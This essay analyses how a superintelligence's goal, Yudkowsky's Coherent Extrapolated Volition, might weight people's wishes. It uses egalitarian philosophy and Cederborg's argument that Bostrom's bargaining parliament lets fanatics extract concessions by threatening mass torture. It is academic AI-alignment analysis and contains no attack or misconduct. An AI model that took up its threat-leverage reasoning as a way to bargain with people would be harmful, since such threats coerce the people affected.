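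This is the gerrymandering that worried Yudkowsky. The word originally meant drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He measures the programmers' influence in bits, where one bit is a single choice between two equally likely options. The three tries he would allow give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and sixteen would give them 4. If each rule's result is, from the programmers' point of view, a random draw from all possible results, the best of three draws will on average be better than 75% of the possibilities, and the best of sixteen better than 94%.

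For the later tries, he suggested methods that don't take everybody's wishes into account. One would extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism. Another would extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of people in "the 99% niceness bracket". So he was prepared to stop counting each living person's wishes before he gave up on a human future, even though he wanted programmers to have no more say than anyone else.

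Even after three failures, he thinks it might be better to go on than to let humanity perish. But he adds that programmers who need more than three tries are incompetent, and that he would say so even if they saved the species. These views are consistent, because one can be glad of a result and still blame people for how they got it.

Yudkowsky also says "Better than being dead", or something close to it, about two other outcomes he would dislike. In one, humanity hands its destiny to an external god, even a humane one. In the other, he learns that he is among the 5% of people whose considered philosophy is pure libertarianism, and that he has thrown away his only chance to free humanity by letting the majority decide.

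In both of these futures, people lose some control over their lives, but life might otherwise be pleasant. People who ask whether survival is worth having under any conditions sometimes have much worse futures in mind. The libertarian also had the same vote as everybody else and lost, so that example doesn't involve uneven weighting. The gerrymandering passage is better evidence that Yudkowsky would accept some unfairness for the sake of survival, though he says only that it "might" be better.

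### Whether anyone could reform the weights

Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about an imperfect start because he expected humanity to correct it. He notes how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and asks whether people today will look like barbarians a few years from now. An unfair weighting might come to look as shameful as segregation does now. If the empty future is a mistake, nobody will be left to correct it, whereas the uneven future still contains Ben and Cleo, who have every reason to object, and Ada, who might change her mind.

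For this reason he describes CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that can rewrite or replace itself. He rejects the alternative of granting each person's wishes separately, which he calls "a one-way hatch". A collective system could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but a system of separate wishes could not change the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent.

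How easily people could correct an uneven weighting depends on how uneven it is. If Ada's weight were 1.5 and Ben's and Cleo's were 1 each, Ben and Cleo could outvote her in a weighted vote on changing the weights. If hers were 3, they could change the weights only if she agreed.

A system that extrapolates people's wishes should already have acted on most of the goodwill Ada would develop later. Yudkowsky wants it to act on regrets before people have them: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If the system could predict that Ada would give up her privileges after fifty years of reflection, it would remove them at the start. If it leaves them in place, she would most likely want to keep them. There is still some hope of correction, since a prediction can be wrong and Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open where humanity's decisions are unpredictable. But the argument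 from correction is weaker for a machine like this than for an ordinary unjust government, whose leaders may not have thought very hard.

It fails altogether if the weights are locked in. Yudkowsky admits that this could happen under his own proposal, since 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of Existential Risk* that Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes both extinction and survival with humanity's potential permanently and drastically reduced. A permanent unfair weighting could be a catastrophe of the second kind, but it could still be much better than extinction. If everyone knows that (10, 1, 1) will last forever, Ben and Cleo have lost their hope of getting 6, but each would still rather have 1 than 0, so the argument about complaints still holds.

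Lock-in even has an advantage for them, because a future that can improve can also get worse. Suppose the uneven future has a probability *p* of turning into the equal one and a probability *q* of turning into the hostile one, where Cleo gets −20. Her expected utility is

6*p* − 20*q* + (1 − *p* − *q*) = 1 + 5*p* − 21*q*

If the weights are locked in, she gets 1 for certain. She should therefore want them to stay open to change only if 5*p* is greater than 21*q*, which means reform must be more than 4.2 times as likely as decline. If they stay open with a 20% chance of reform and a 10% chance of decline, her expected utility is −0.1, slightly worse than in the empty future.

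### If someone falls below zero

The case for survival is strongest when nobody's life is worse than not existing. Yudkowsky writes that even if most of humanity turned out to be selfish, they wouldn't vote to put themselves in an everlasting hell. But this is reassuring only about people with enough weight to block such a result, and they need protection least.

The argument about complaints fails once anyone falls below zero. In the hostile future, (10, 1, −20), Cleo has a complaint that the empty future would resolve. She would also have one at (10, 1, −0.1), however much Ada gained. People who put survival first can retreat to the claim that a human future is better than an empty one whenever everyone is at zero or above. That claim still covers the uneven future, and it also covers the exclusive one if they accept the full Pareto principle.

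Some of them will want to claim more. If they are willing to add up utilities, they can say that (10, 1, −2) is better than nothing because its total is 9. They then have to tell Cleo that Ada's gain makes up for her loss, which they didn't have to do in the uneven case. Adding up also makes the hostile future worse than nothing, since its total is −9. A million groups like that total −9 million, so the larger the hostile future is, the stronger the reason to prefer the empty one.

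They could also argue that the bad period might end. Suppose Cleo lives first under the hostile weighting and then under the equal one, and her utility builds up evenly over time. If the hostile period lasts for a fraction *t* of her life, her total utility is 6 − 26*t*, which is positive if *t* is below about 23%. If she dies before the reform, only later people benefit from it, and she would still have been better off with the empty future.

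## Equality and fairness as reasons to prefer nothing

Nobody in the uneven future, (10, 1, 1), would be better off with nothing, whereas Cleo would be in the hostile one. So anyone who still thinks the empty future is better than the uneven one must base that view on the unfairness itself.

### Two objections to inequality

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguished two kinds of egalitarians. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so inequality makes a world worse however it came about. *Deontic* egalitarians think people should aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as everyone's right to an equal share. They object to how someone produced an inequality and don't think the result is bad in itself.

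Parfit imagines people who are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unevenly among them. A telic egalitarian has a reason to collect the goods and start again, but a deontic egalitarian may have none, since nobody did anything wrong. If an unforeseeable bug in a machine gave Ada ten times as much as Ben, a telic egalitarian would regret the inequality as much as if Ada had rigged the machine, while a deontic egalitarian might object only if she had rigged it.

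Another of his examples is a divided world, in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and the people on each side don't know the others exist. Half the population is at 100 and half at 200. The alternative is a world with everyone at 140. People are better off on average in the unequal world (150 against 140), nobody has wronged anybody, and the inequality can't cause envy or servility because neither half knows the other exists. So anyone who prefers the equal world because of its equality must be a telic egalitarian.

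Only the telic view can directly support the claim that the empty future is *better* than the uneven one. The deontic view could at most support refusing to bring about the uneven future.

### Temkin's reply to the levelling down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, as telic egalitarians believe, removing it must be an improvement in one way, even if nobody gains. If half the population were blind, for example, blinding the other half would make everyone equal. Critics object that this would not be good in any way, which is a stronger claim than that it would be wrong or make things worse on the whole. Parfit calls this the *levelling down objection*.

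The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the objection gets much of its force from a principle that people rarely state or defend. He calls it the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. Temkin thinks the Slogan is false, but if it were true, the objection would succeed, because inequality that harms nobody couldn't be bad.

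His first counterexample comes from Parfit. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they wait, the parents will be slightly worse off, but their children will have better lives than the children they would have had now. These would be different children, because they would come from different eggs and sperm. The wasteful policy isn't worse for the children born under it, because they wouldn't exist otherwise, and it isn't worse for the children who would have been born later, because they never exist. Most people still think the wasteful policy is worse, even though it is worse for no one.

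Someone could save the Slogan by applying it only where the same people exist in both outcomes. Temkin's second counterexample therefore compares two afterlives for the same people. In one, saints fare better than sinners, as both groups deserve. In the other, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, but many people think there is something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints.

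Broome answers that the second afterlife *is* worse for somebody, because the saints suffer an injustice and that is bad for them. Temkin doubts this. The saints may not know that the sinners exist, or may be good enough to be pleased for them. Even if the injustice does harm the saints, other benefits could make up for it while still leaving the sinners better off than they are, and Temkin thinks the result would still be worse. He also imagines an afterlife with no saints at all, in which sinners fare better than even saints would deserve. If that is unjust, the only people it could be bad for are the sinners, who are faring well.

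Broome sees no injustice in that last case, because he thinks justice of this kind concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin replies that people also object to punishing the innocent and to excessive punishments, whatever anyone else gets. On Broome's account, a world where everyone's life is wretched could be as just as one where decent people do well and thugs do badly, as long as the decent people are proportionately better off in both.

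These examples make a good case against the Slogan, but they don't show that *inequality* can be bad when it harms no one. The afterlife case depends on what the saints and sinners did, whereas Ada needn't have done anything wicked. According to Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, Parfit thought one could keep the levelling down objection without the Slogan. One can accept that some things are bad without being bad for anybody, and still find it implausible that inequality is bad when it doesn't harm even the worst off. Temkin thinks this merely denies what egalitarians assert. He asks whether it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see, and whether unfairness is bad. He expects most people to say yes to both.

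He also argues that people who define well-being as getting what one wants can't easily use the Slogan against equality. Many people deeply want equality, so on that definition inequality makes them worse off. But Ben's utility of 1 already takes such wishes into account, so an egalitarian who prefers the empty future must think that inequality is bad beyond how much anyone would mind it on reflection.

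Temkin accepts that it does. Yet he doesn't think it would be better to blind everyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He points out that other ideals also have terrible implications if pursued alone. Someone who cared only about justice would refuse to imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives. In a later article, *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he adds that any reasonable egalitarian will value things besides equality. He also thinks inequality is bad only when it is unfair, so he wouldn't object if Ben and Cleo had freely chosen to give Ada more.

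Parfit (2012) thought that valuing other things was not a sufficient defence, because a theory can imply sensible overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. That is a reasonable criticism, but the choice between the uneven and empty futures depends on the overall verdict, which depends on how much equality matters compared with everything else.

### How much equality would have to matter

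Temkin favours a simple way of measuring the badness of inequality, which Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, states exactly. Take every pair of people, find the difference between their levels of well-being, and add up the differences. (One leaves out any difference that is the worse-off person's own fault.) In the uneven future, Ada is 9 above Ben and 9 above Cleo, and Ben and Cleo are level, so the gaps total 18. The utilities total 12. A telic egalitarian who also cares about utility could then score each future as

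value = sum of utilities − *k* × sum of gaps

where *k* is how much utility it would be worth giving up to close a gap of 1 between two people. The uneven future scores 12 − 18*k* and the empty future scores 0, so the empty future wins only if *k* is more than 2/3.

| Future | Sum of utilities | Sum of gaps | Empty future wins if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 0 | no value of *k* |
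| Uneven | 12 | 18 | 2/3 |
| Exclusive | 10 | 20 | 1/2 |

Gustafsson's argument shows that a *k* of 2/3 is large. He compares a population in which one person has 2 and everyone else has 1 with a population in which everyone has 1. With three people, (2, 1, 1) scores 4 − 2*k* and (1, 1, 1) scores 3. If *k* is more than 1/2, it would be better overall for the best-off person to lose a unit that nobody else gains. Egalitarians like Temkin, who say that levelling down is good in one way but bad on the whole, have to keep *k* below 1/2 to avoid this, and the uneven future is then better than the empty one.

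With *n* people, the lucky person is 1 above each of the other *n* − 1, so *k* has to be less than 1/(*n* − 1). In a world of eight billion people, that limit is about one eight-billionth. Gustafsson concludes that inequality can have practically no weight on this measure, since the population could be arbitrarily large.

Any *k* below his limit also rules out preferring the empty future to *any* future in which somebody is above zero and nobody is below it. When neither of two people is below zero, the gap between them is at most the sum of their utilities. Each person is in *n* − 1 pairs, so the gaps total at most *n* − 1 times the sum of everyone's utilities. With *k* below 1/(*n* − 1), the penalty for inequality is therefore always smaller than the sum of utilities.

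An egalitarian could avoid the limit by penalising large gaps more heavily, for instance by squaring each gap before adding them up. The uneven future then has a penalty of 162*k*, while (2, 1, 1) has a penalty of only 2*k*. With a *k* of 0.1, the uneven future scores −4.2, but (2, 1, 1) still beats (1, 1, 1). However, this egalitarian has to approve of levelling down in another case. Everybody is better off at (1, 1, 1) than at (0, 0, 0), and both are perfectly equal, so equality gives no reason to prefer the second. Anyone who prefers (0, 0, 0) to (10, 1, 1) should therefore prefer (1, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 1) even more strongly, however they measure inequality. This means accepting that it would be better overall for Ada to lose 9 while Ben and Cleo gain nothing.

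Temkin himself pointed out another odd result of adding up the gaps. If one person has 100 and another has 0, the gaps total 100. If 500 people have 100 and 500 others have 99.99, there are 250,000 gaps of 0.01, which total 2,500. The second inequality counts as 25 times as bad, although hardly anyone would notice it.

Measures that use averages avoid this. The best known is the *Gini coefficient*, *G*, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps, counting each pair twice, divided by 2*n*² times the mean. For the uneven future that is 36/(2 × 9 × 4), or 0.5. A common way to combine *G* with well-being is to multiply the mean by (1 − *G*), which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. The equal future scores 6 and the exclusive one about 1.1. If nobody is below zero, *G* can't reach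 1, so the score never falls below the empty future's zero.

This score, the mean multiplied by (1 − *G*), equals the earlier formula with *k* set to 1/*n* and the value divided by *n*. For three people, *k* is 1/3, and for any population it is a little below Gustafsson's limit. Gustafsson notes that egalitarians who use averages give up an idea Temkin found compelling, that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it is worse when two people are.

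Many people who call themselves egalitarians care mainly about helping those who have least. Parfit calls this the priority view. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. If we add up the square roots of people's utilities, for example, the equal future scores about 7.3, the uneven one 5.2, the exclusive one 3.2 and the empty one 0. Every gain counts for something, so the uneven future ranks above the empty one however much priority Ben and Cleo get.

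### Inequality and domination

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, comes closer to defending a preference for nothing. He finds it hard to see why an unequal distribution should be bad in itself. He thinks inequality is bad because of the relations it creates between people. It lets some people dominate others, and it marks some as inferior and makes them servile.

He compares two societies. The first is rich but full of servility and exploitation, with half the people at a well-being level of 100 and half at 150. In the second, everyone is at 99. He argues that an egalitarian could prefer the second even though it is worse for everybody, because ending domination may matter more than the lost well-being. He admits that this may sound counterintuitive. It contradicts even the weaker Pareto principle, at least if that principle is about well-being.

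The people in his example lose either 1 or 51, and they get a society of equals in return. The empty future would end any domination of Ben and Cleo, but it would leave them no society to live in. Both are also above zero in the uneven future, even allowing for how much they would mind Ada's power over them. O'Neill's reasons might not apply to every uneven future. He sees no egalitarian objection to inequality in the divided world, so he might see none if Ada lived in a distant galaxy and never interacted with the others.

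Temkin, O'Neill and Broome do not claim that an unfair future is worse than nothing when everyone in it has positive wellbeing, although Broome's theory of fairness might seem to imply this.

### Fair shares of nothing

For Broome, fairness is about claims. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to *her*. Other good reasons to give it to her are not claims. Sick people may have a claim to see a doctor, for example, and children have a claim to their parents' attention. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which means satisfying equal claims equally.

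As Christian Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, this makes fairness entirely comparative. If everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, the distribution is perfectly fair, even if that amount is nothing. So if Ada, Ben and Cleo have equal claims, the empty future and the equal future are both perfectly fair, and the uneven future is not.

Broome thinks claims also create a separate requirement to satisfy them, and the empty future satisfies none, so he doesn't conclude that people should choose it. Piller gives the example of a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, but not all three. If their claims are equal, the only perfectly fair option is to treat nobody, yet the doctor should obviously treat someone. Broome (1998) goes further in *Kamm on fairness*, where he discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He thinks tossing a coin is the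 only fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

*Fairness* has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Most people wouldn't call a doctor who let three patients die perfectly fair. *Fairness between competing claims* argues that there are problems with Broome's view that fairness doesn't itself require satisfying claims. If fairness does require this, the empty future is unfair too, since it leaves everyone's claim unsatisfied.

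Broome's theory doesn't specify how much good outweighs how much unfairness, and Piller thinks unfairness sometimes outweighs the good. Two children who can't agree on a family outing may each prefer staying home to drawing lots and seeing the other win. Two rival firms may each prefer that the government withhold a benefit rather than give it to the other. But in these cases the loser may end up worse off than if nobody had won, which is below zero in the terms of the example. A firm that falls behind its competitor loses business, and a child who has to watch a sibling win may have a miserable afternoon. So these cases don't show that unfairness can outweigh the good when everyone is better off than they would be with nothing.

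### A lottery for control

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi suggests a less drastic way to deal with favouritism than giving up the future. When only Ben or Cleo can have something, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ben.

On Broome's view, this is because Ben and Cleo have equal claims, and tossing a coin treats them equally by giving each the same chance. This is only second best, because one of them still gets the thing and the other doesn't. Withholding it from both would be perfectly fair, but wasteful.

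The three people could draw lots in the same way to decide whose wishes the superintelligence will favour. The possible results are (10, 1, 1), (1, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 10). If each has a one-in-three chance, everybody's expected utility is 4. The total is 12 whoever wins, the same as if the superintelligence favoured Ada without a draw. Before the draw, Ben can no longer complain that the arrangement favours her. The empty future would also remove that complaint, but the three would lose all 12 units of utility.

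If Ada really had a stronger claim, she could have a better chance. Suppose her claim is three times as strong as each of the others', so she gets a 60% chance and Ben and Cleo get 20% each. Her expected utility is then 6.4, and theirs is 2.8 each.

The lottery doesn't satisfy a telic egalitarian, because the gaps still total 18 after the draw. It is also worse for everyone in expectation than the equal future, in which each would get 6 for certain, so it makes sense only when the equal future isn't available. Somebody must also be able to run the draw and enforce the result, which is hard if Ada already controls the machine. The case for the lottery also depends on Ben or Cleo leaving the others at 1 if they won. Giving Cleo an equal chance would be a bad idea if her wishes for the others were cruel.

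### Refusing to take part

Deontic egalitarians can object to the uneven future without claiming that the empty one is better. Suppose Ada orders a programmer to enter the uneven weights, and refusing would lead to the empty future. The programmer might think (10, 1, 1) is the better outcome and still refuse, because entering the weights would mean treating Ben and Cleo as less important than Ada. If the uneven future came about by accident, the programmer could be relieved.

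Many people already think this way about killing. Parfit describes a natural process that will kill many people unless somebody kills one person as a means of saving them. Many of us would say that the many deaths would be the worse outcome, but that we still ought not to kill the one person.

Parfit thought deontic egalitarians could avoid the levelling down objection altogether. They can say that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim that the others be lowered to theirs. On this view, Ben and Cleo have a claim to 6 each. If nobody can give them that, they have no claim that Ada should get 0, so their claims provide no reason to prefer the empty future.

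O'Neill denies that the deontic view always avoids the objection. If people have a duty to *promote* equality, they have a reason to bring it about even when this makes everybody worse off, which seems as strange as saying that such a result would be good in one way. He accepts that a duty merely to treat people as equals might avoid the problem. The programmer can appeal to this narrower duty, since she is refusing to treat people unequally and isn't trying to make them equally well off.

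Her refusal is still harder to defend than a refusal to kill. The person who would be killed has every reason to object. Ben and Cleo would tell the programmer to go ahead if she could ask them, because they would each get 1 if she did and 0 if she refused. It is odd to refuse to wrong people in a way they would want. She could reply that they would agree only because Ada had left them no better choice. That is a good reason to blame Ada if Ada could have offered them the equal future, but it doesn't make the refusal any better for Ben and Cleo. The programmer could instead say that people can't validly give up some kinds of equal standing, just as many people think nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery. This is probably her best argument, though it means she is no longer refusing for Ben and Cleo's sake.

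Even if she is entitled to refuse to enter the weights herself, she might not be entitled to stop somebody else from entering them. Sabotaging the machine would take 10 from Ada and 1 each from Ben and Cleo. If she refuses because she hopes Ada will offer better terms, her reason is strategic and doesn't depend on any of these views about equality.

### Whether an empty world is an equal one

Parfit's lecture considers only outcomes that contain the same people. The table similarly gives Ada, Ben and Cleo a zero each in the empty future. They are alive when the machine starts, so it makes sense to compare how well off they are. But the zeros are measured from the empty future itself, and they represent equal lives only by stipulation. If Ada had already lived forty good years and Ben forty hard ones, their lives as a whole would be unequal even if humanity ended that day.

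An empty future has no inequality among the people who would have been born later, because they never exist. For a telic egalitarian who thinks only that inequality is bad, a lifeless planet is therefore as good in this one respect as a perfectly equal society. This is a weak reason to prefer an empty future. Gustafsson cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who found it implausible that an equal distribution of something neither good nor bad could have any value in itself. An empty future might also contain inequality, since it could include non-human minds, some much worse off than others.

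Other egalitarians think equality between two people is positively good. Gustafsson attributes a view of this kind to Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose each pair of equally well-off people adds some amount *e* to the value of a future. The uneven future has one such pair, Ben and Cleo, so its value is 12 − 18*k* + *e*. A future with no people has no pairs, so it is better only if *k* is above (12 + *e*)/18. If the empty future instead contains three people, all at zero, it has three equal pairs and a value of 3*e*, so it is better if *k* is above (12 − 2*e*)/18. This kind of egalitarian's preference can therefore depend on whether the empty future has anyone in it.

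Some philosophers say that a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero, so existing can't be better for them. Huemer replies that a life worth living is certainly no worse for them than not existing. He also thinks it is reasonable to treat not existing as equivalent to zero well-being, because a well-informed, self-interested person with a good life would be glad to exist. But he accepts that comparisons between populations of different sizes are notoriously puzzling, and that egalitarians may not want to rely much on them.

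Telic egalitarians also have to decide whose levels to compare. Parfit thought their most natural answer was everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. On that view, the empty future leaves all the inequalities of the past in place, and a good future would add to them. Suppose three people lived in the past at level 1, and three more could live in the future at level 6. If the second three never live, the utilities total 3 and there are no gaps. If they do, the utilities total 21, but each of them is 5 above each of the first three, so the gaps total 45. By the earlier formula, it is better that they never live if *k* is more than 0.4. An egalitarian with a *k* of 0.5 would accept the uneven future when comparing only Ada, Ben and Cleo, but would reject this perfectly equal future because people in the past had worse lives.

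O'Neill avoids this result because he thinks egalitarian reasons don't apply between people who could never have had anything to do with one another. People alive today can't dominate the Incas, for example. But on his view the value of equality lies in how people live together, and nobody lives together in a future without people.

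## Weightings that are worse than nothing

The hostile future, (10, 1, −20), has so far been an assumption. Cleo is worse off in it than in the empty future, but it isn't obvious why a system built to serve people's wishes would do that to her. It might happen because some people want others to suffer and the system's rules let them cause it. The suffering might also fall on minds that have no vote. Both could happen even if every voter had the same number of votes.

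### Bargaining as if by lot

Suppose every living person has a delegate in a parliament that decides what a superintelligence will do. The delegate is a model of that person's extrapolated volition and bargains on their behalf. Arbital borrows this parliament from Bostrom, who outlined it in a 2009 blog post.

If the delegates knew that 51% of the votes would win, the larger side would have no reason to offer the smaller one anything. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates must therefore bargain as if one vote, drawn at random, will decide the outcome. A group with 10% of the votes then expects a 10% chance of getting everything it wants, so everyone else has a reason to offer it a compromise. The draw never takes place, and the parliament just counts the votes after the bargaining.

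A draw like this is called a *random dictatorship* because the person whose vote is drawn decides alone. Here it is the disagreement point, what each delegate expects if there is no deal.

Thomas Cederborg, an AI researcher, noticed in 2023 that the rule rewards people who want to hurt others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, which rules out errors from faulty extrapolation. He also has the delegates vote only once, on what successor the system should build, because separate votes on separate questions could leave the system preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

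A few people in his example are fanatics. They think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise, and they aren't pretending to think so to get a better deal. But they would give up a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

Suppose one person in a thousand is a fanatic. Let an ordinary person's utility be 1 in the future they would like best, −1,000 under the lesser punishment and −10 million under the worst. (These numbers are invented.) Without a deal, an ordinary person's delegate expects

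0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000,000) ≈ −9,999

The lesser punishment, even if it is certain, has a value of only −1,000, so the delegate does better by agreeing to vote for it. The fanatics' delegates do better too, because otherwise they would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishing anybody. So nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The heretics had 99.9% of the votes and could have voted in a future they liked. They didn't, because the rules made their delegates act as if any vote for the worst punishment might decide the outcome. The procedure satisfies anonymity, since everyone's vote counted equally, yet it leaves 999 in every 1,000 people far below zero.

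The figure of −1,000 greatly understates how bad Cederborg's own lesser punishment is. For each heretic, the system creates 10¹⁵ minds, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments these minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the superintelligence could think of something far worse.

### What a threat is worth

Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital accepts the objection and gives a simpler version of it. Suppose 1% of people, whom he calls trolls, sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and nothing at all counts as zero. Without a deal, everybody else expects

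0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

If bargaining starts from a random dictatorship, the trolls can demand that all the world's resources go to their own projects in return for doing no harm. Everybody else will gain by agreeing, because even a deal that leaves them at zero is better for them than the starting point. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start the bargaining there. He adds that anyone who might miss the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to build CEV.

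Strictly, the sum shows only the worst deal that the other 99% would accept. The trolls would also gain from a much smaller concession, so the result depends on how the delegates bargain. One well-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Suppose there are ninety-nine ordinary people and one troll, who would be equally happy to have all the resources or to create hell. If the troll gets a share *x* of the resources, the troll's utility is *x* and everyone else's is 1 − *x*. When hell has a utility of −*h*, Nash's rule gives the troll

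*x* = 0.01 + 0.0001*h*

up to a maximum of 1.

| Utility of hell | What an ordinary person expects without a deal | Troll's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| −9,900 | −98.01 | 100% |

So under this rule, with Yudkowsky's numbers, the threat only doubles the troll's share. But the troll gets a larger share by threatening a worse hell, and gets everything if the hell is bad enough.

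*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) makes the same point about the parliament in general, that people get more power the more harm they want to do. Arbital had used animal rights to show that the parliament could protect something only a minority cared about. Cederborg answers with two activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew more, and he would want most people punished if he found that they would still choose to eat meat after full reflection. Nobody could tell the two apart in an argument, but Jeff would have far more influence in the parliament.

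The trolls can also ask for less than hell or the whole world. In one of Cederborg's variants, half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to have the other half punished, and they accept. In another, a man who wants everyone else punished drops the demand in exchange for extra influence over distant galaxies. Nobody has to fall below zero in that case, but the result is uneven even though the parliament began with equal votes.

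### Replies to Cederborg

A commenter on the 2023 post guesses that nobody's extrapolated volition would be fanatical, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and wouldn't endorse it on reflection. The commenter adds that fanatics are rare anyway, so their votes would count for little. But the expected harm depends on how bad the worst outcome is as well as how likely it is. If hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, one fanatic in a million is enough to push everybody else's expected value below zero. The argument about reflection is stronger, but it is a guess about what eight billion people would want on reflection, and a few exceptions would be enough to make it wrong.

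The same commenter suggests that future minds could be designed so that their worst suffering is about as intense as their greatest happiness, which doesn't seem to be true of evolved animals. This would work well, because with hell at −1, a 1% chance of it lowers an ordinary person's expectation only to 0.98, and Nash's rule gives the troll 1.01% of the resources. However, the delegates in the parliament represent people alive now, who are evolved animals.

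Another reader thinks the argument needs utilities that can fall without limit, and that human preferences have a floor. If so, the lesser punishment and the worst one may both lie close to it, and nobody would accept the first for certain to avoid a small chance of the second. Cederborg agrees about that case but doubts it would arise, because a superintelligence using all its ingenuity could devise something much worse than any horror a heretic could understand. A floor doesn't refute Yudkowsky's version either, since his arithmetic still works with a floor at −100.

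A third proposal would give everyone a right to leave. No outcome could include anyone who didn't consent to being there, and suicide would always be possible. No life could then be much worse than not existing, at least for people who care mainly about what happens to themselves. Cederborg replies that the fanatics could carry out the lesser punishment even if the heretics were gone, because it torments others the heretics care about. But if those minds could leave too, as the proposal's wording seems to require, this particular punishment would be impossible. The right to leave would not stop anyone from demanding extra galaxies.

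Another reply is that, in practice, powerful governments would compare any such scheme with acting alone and would never agree to this one. Cederborg accepts that the parliament is probably no longer an option now that people know about its flaw. But he is worried because a fairly well-known proposal had the flaw for years before anyone noticed.

### Majorities, obsessives and vetoes

Removing the imaginary draw takes leverage away from the trolls, but also from every other minority. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg supposes that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the system hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting theorists want a rule to satisfy the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires it to choose any option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. A system that met this standard would have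 to inflict the harm. The problem seldom comes up in ordinary politics because a majority that barely cares won't risk a civil war to persecute half a country, but a majority with a superintelligence to do the persecuting wouldn't face that risk.

An equally weighted sum of utilities handles this case well. If fifty-one people would each gain 0.1 and forty-nine would each lose 100, the sum is 5.1 − 4,900, so the system leaves the minority alone. But utilities have to be put on a common scale before they can be added, and doing this with the equal variance method can let one obsessive person decide the whole future. Cederborg's example is Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless.

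Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. His standard deviation is about 1/√*N*. Dividing his utilities by this makes the gap between his favourite and the rest about √*N*. An ordinary person who gives half the outcomes a 1 and the other half a 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so their gap becomes 2. With a million outcomes, Bob's gap is about 1,000 and he can outvote more than 490 people. With 10²² outcomes, it is about 10¹¹ and he can outvote everyone else alive, even if they all think his favourite is the worst outcome. A superintelligence choosing among designs for its successor could easily have that many options.

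One could instead restrict the parliament to Pareto improvements. Cederborg thinks the delegates would then have nothing to vote for, because in a group of billions any action, including doing nothing, makes things worse for somebody. If doing nothing is the standard of comparison, it can't be worse for anyone, so it remains an option, but it could easily be the only one. A fanatic might sincerely prefer no world to a world of unpunished heretics. That fanatic would be below zero in a future where everyone else had 6, and could block it.

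This is awkward for anyone who holds that a human future is better than an empty one whenever nobody falls below zero. A single fanatic would make an otherwise excellent future fail that test. They could avoid this by ignoring any loss that consists only in other people not suffering, which is close to what Cederborg proposes.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's remedy is the filter that counts a wish about Steve only if it shows concern for his well-being or if he approves of counting it. A fanatic's wish to punish heretics meets neither condition. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for the worst punishment, so the other delegates would not have to make concessions to prevent it. The same rule protects everyone whose wishes the system consults.

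Cederborg argues that a system with this kind of protection no longer does what a group wants. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. The system can change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy or about obeying the group. A system that does what the group wants will change Dave, but a system that gives him a say over wishes about him will leave him alone. But this conclusion depends on a rather strict idea of doing what a group wants. Many people would say that a country whose constitution protects individuals from the majority still does, on the whole, what its people want.

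His larger claim is that, from the point of view of almost any human individual, an AI is better in expectation than extinction only if that person has real influence over wishes about her. On this view, launching any version of CEV without such a safeguard would be worse for Cleo than the empty future, even if the system worked as its designers intended.

Cederborg argues partly by comparing a group to a single person. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind. A system that does what Gregg wants will kill all his cells, and nobody would call this a malfunction. Likewise, he says, there is no reason to expect that serving a group will be good for the individuals in it. An AI that cares nothing about people might kill them all, but one that has adopted other people's wishes about Cleo could do much worse to her.

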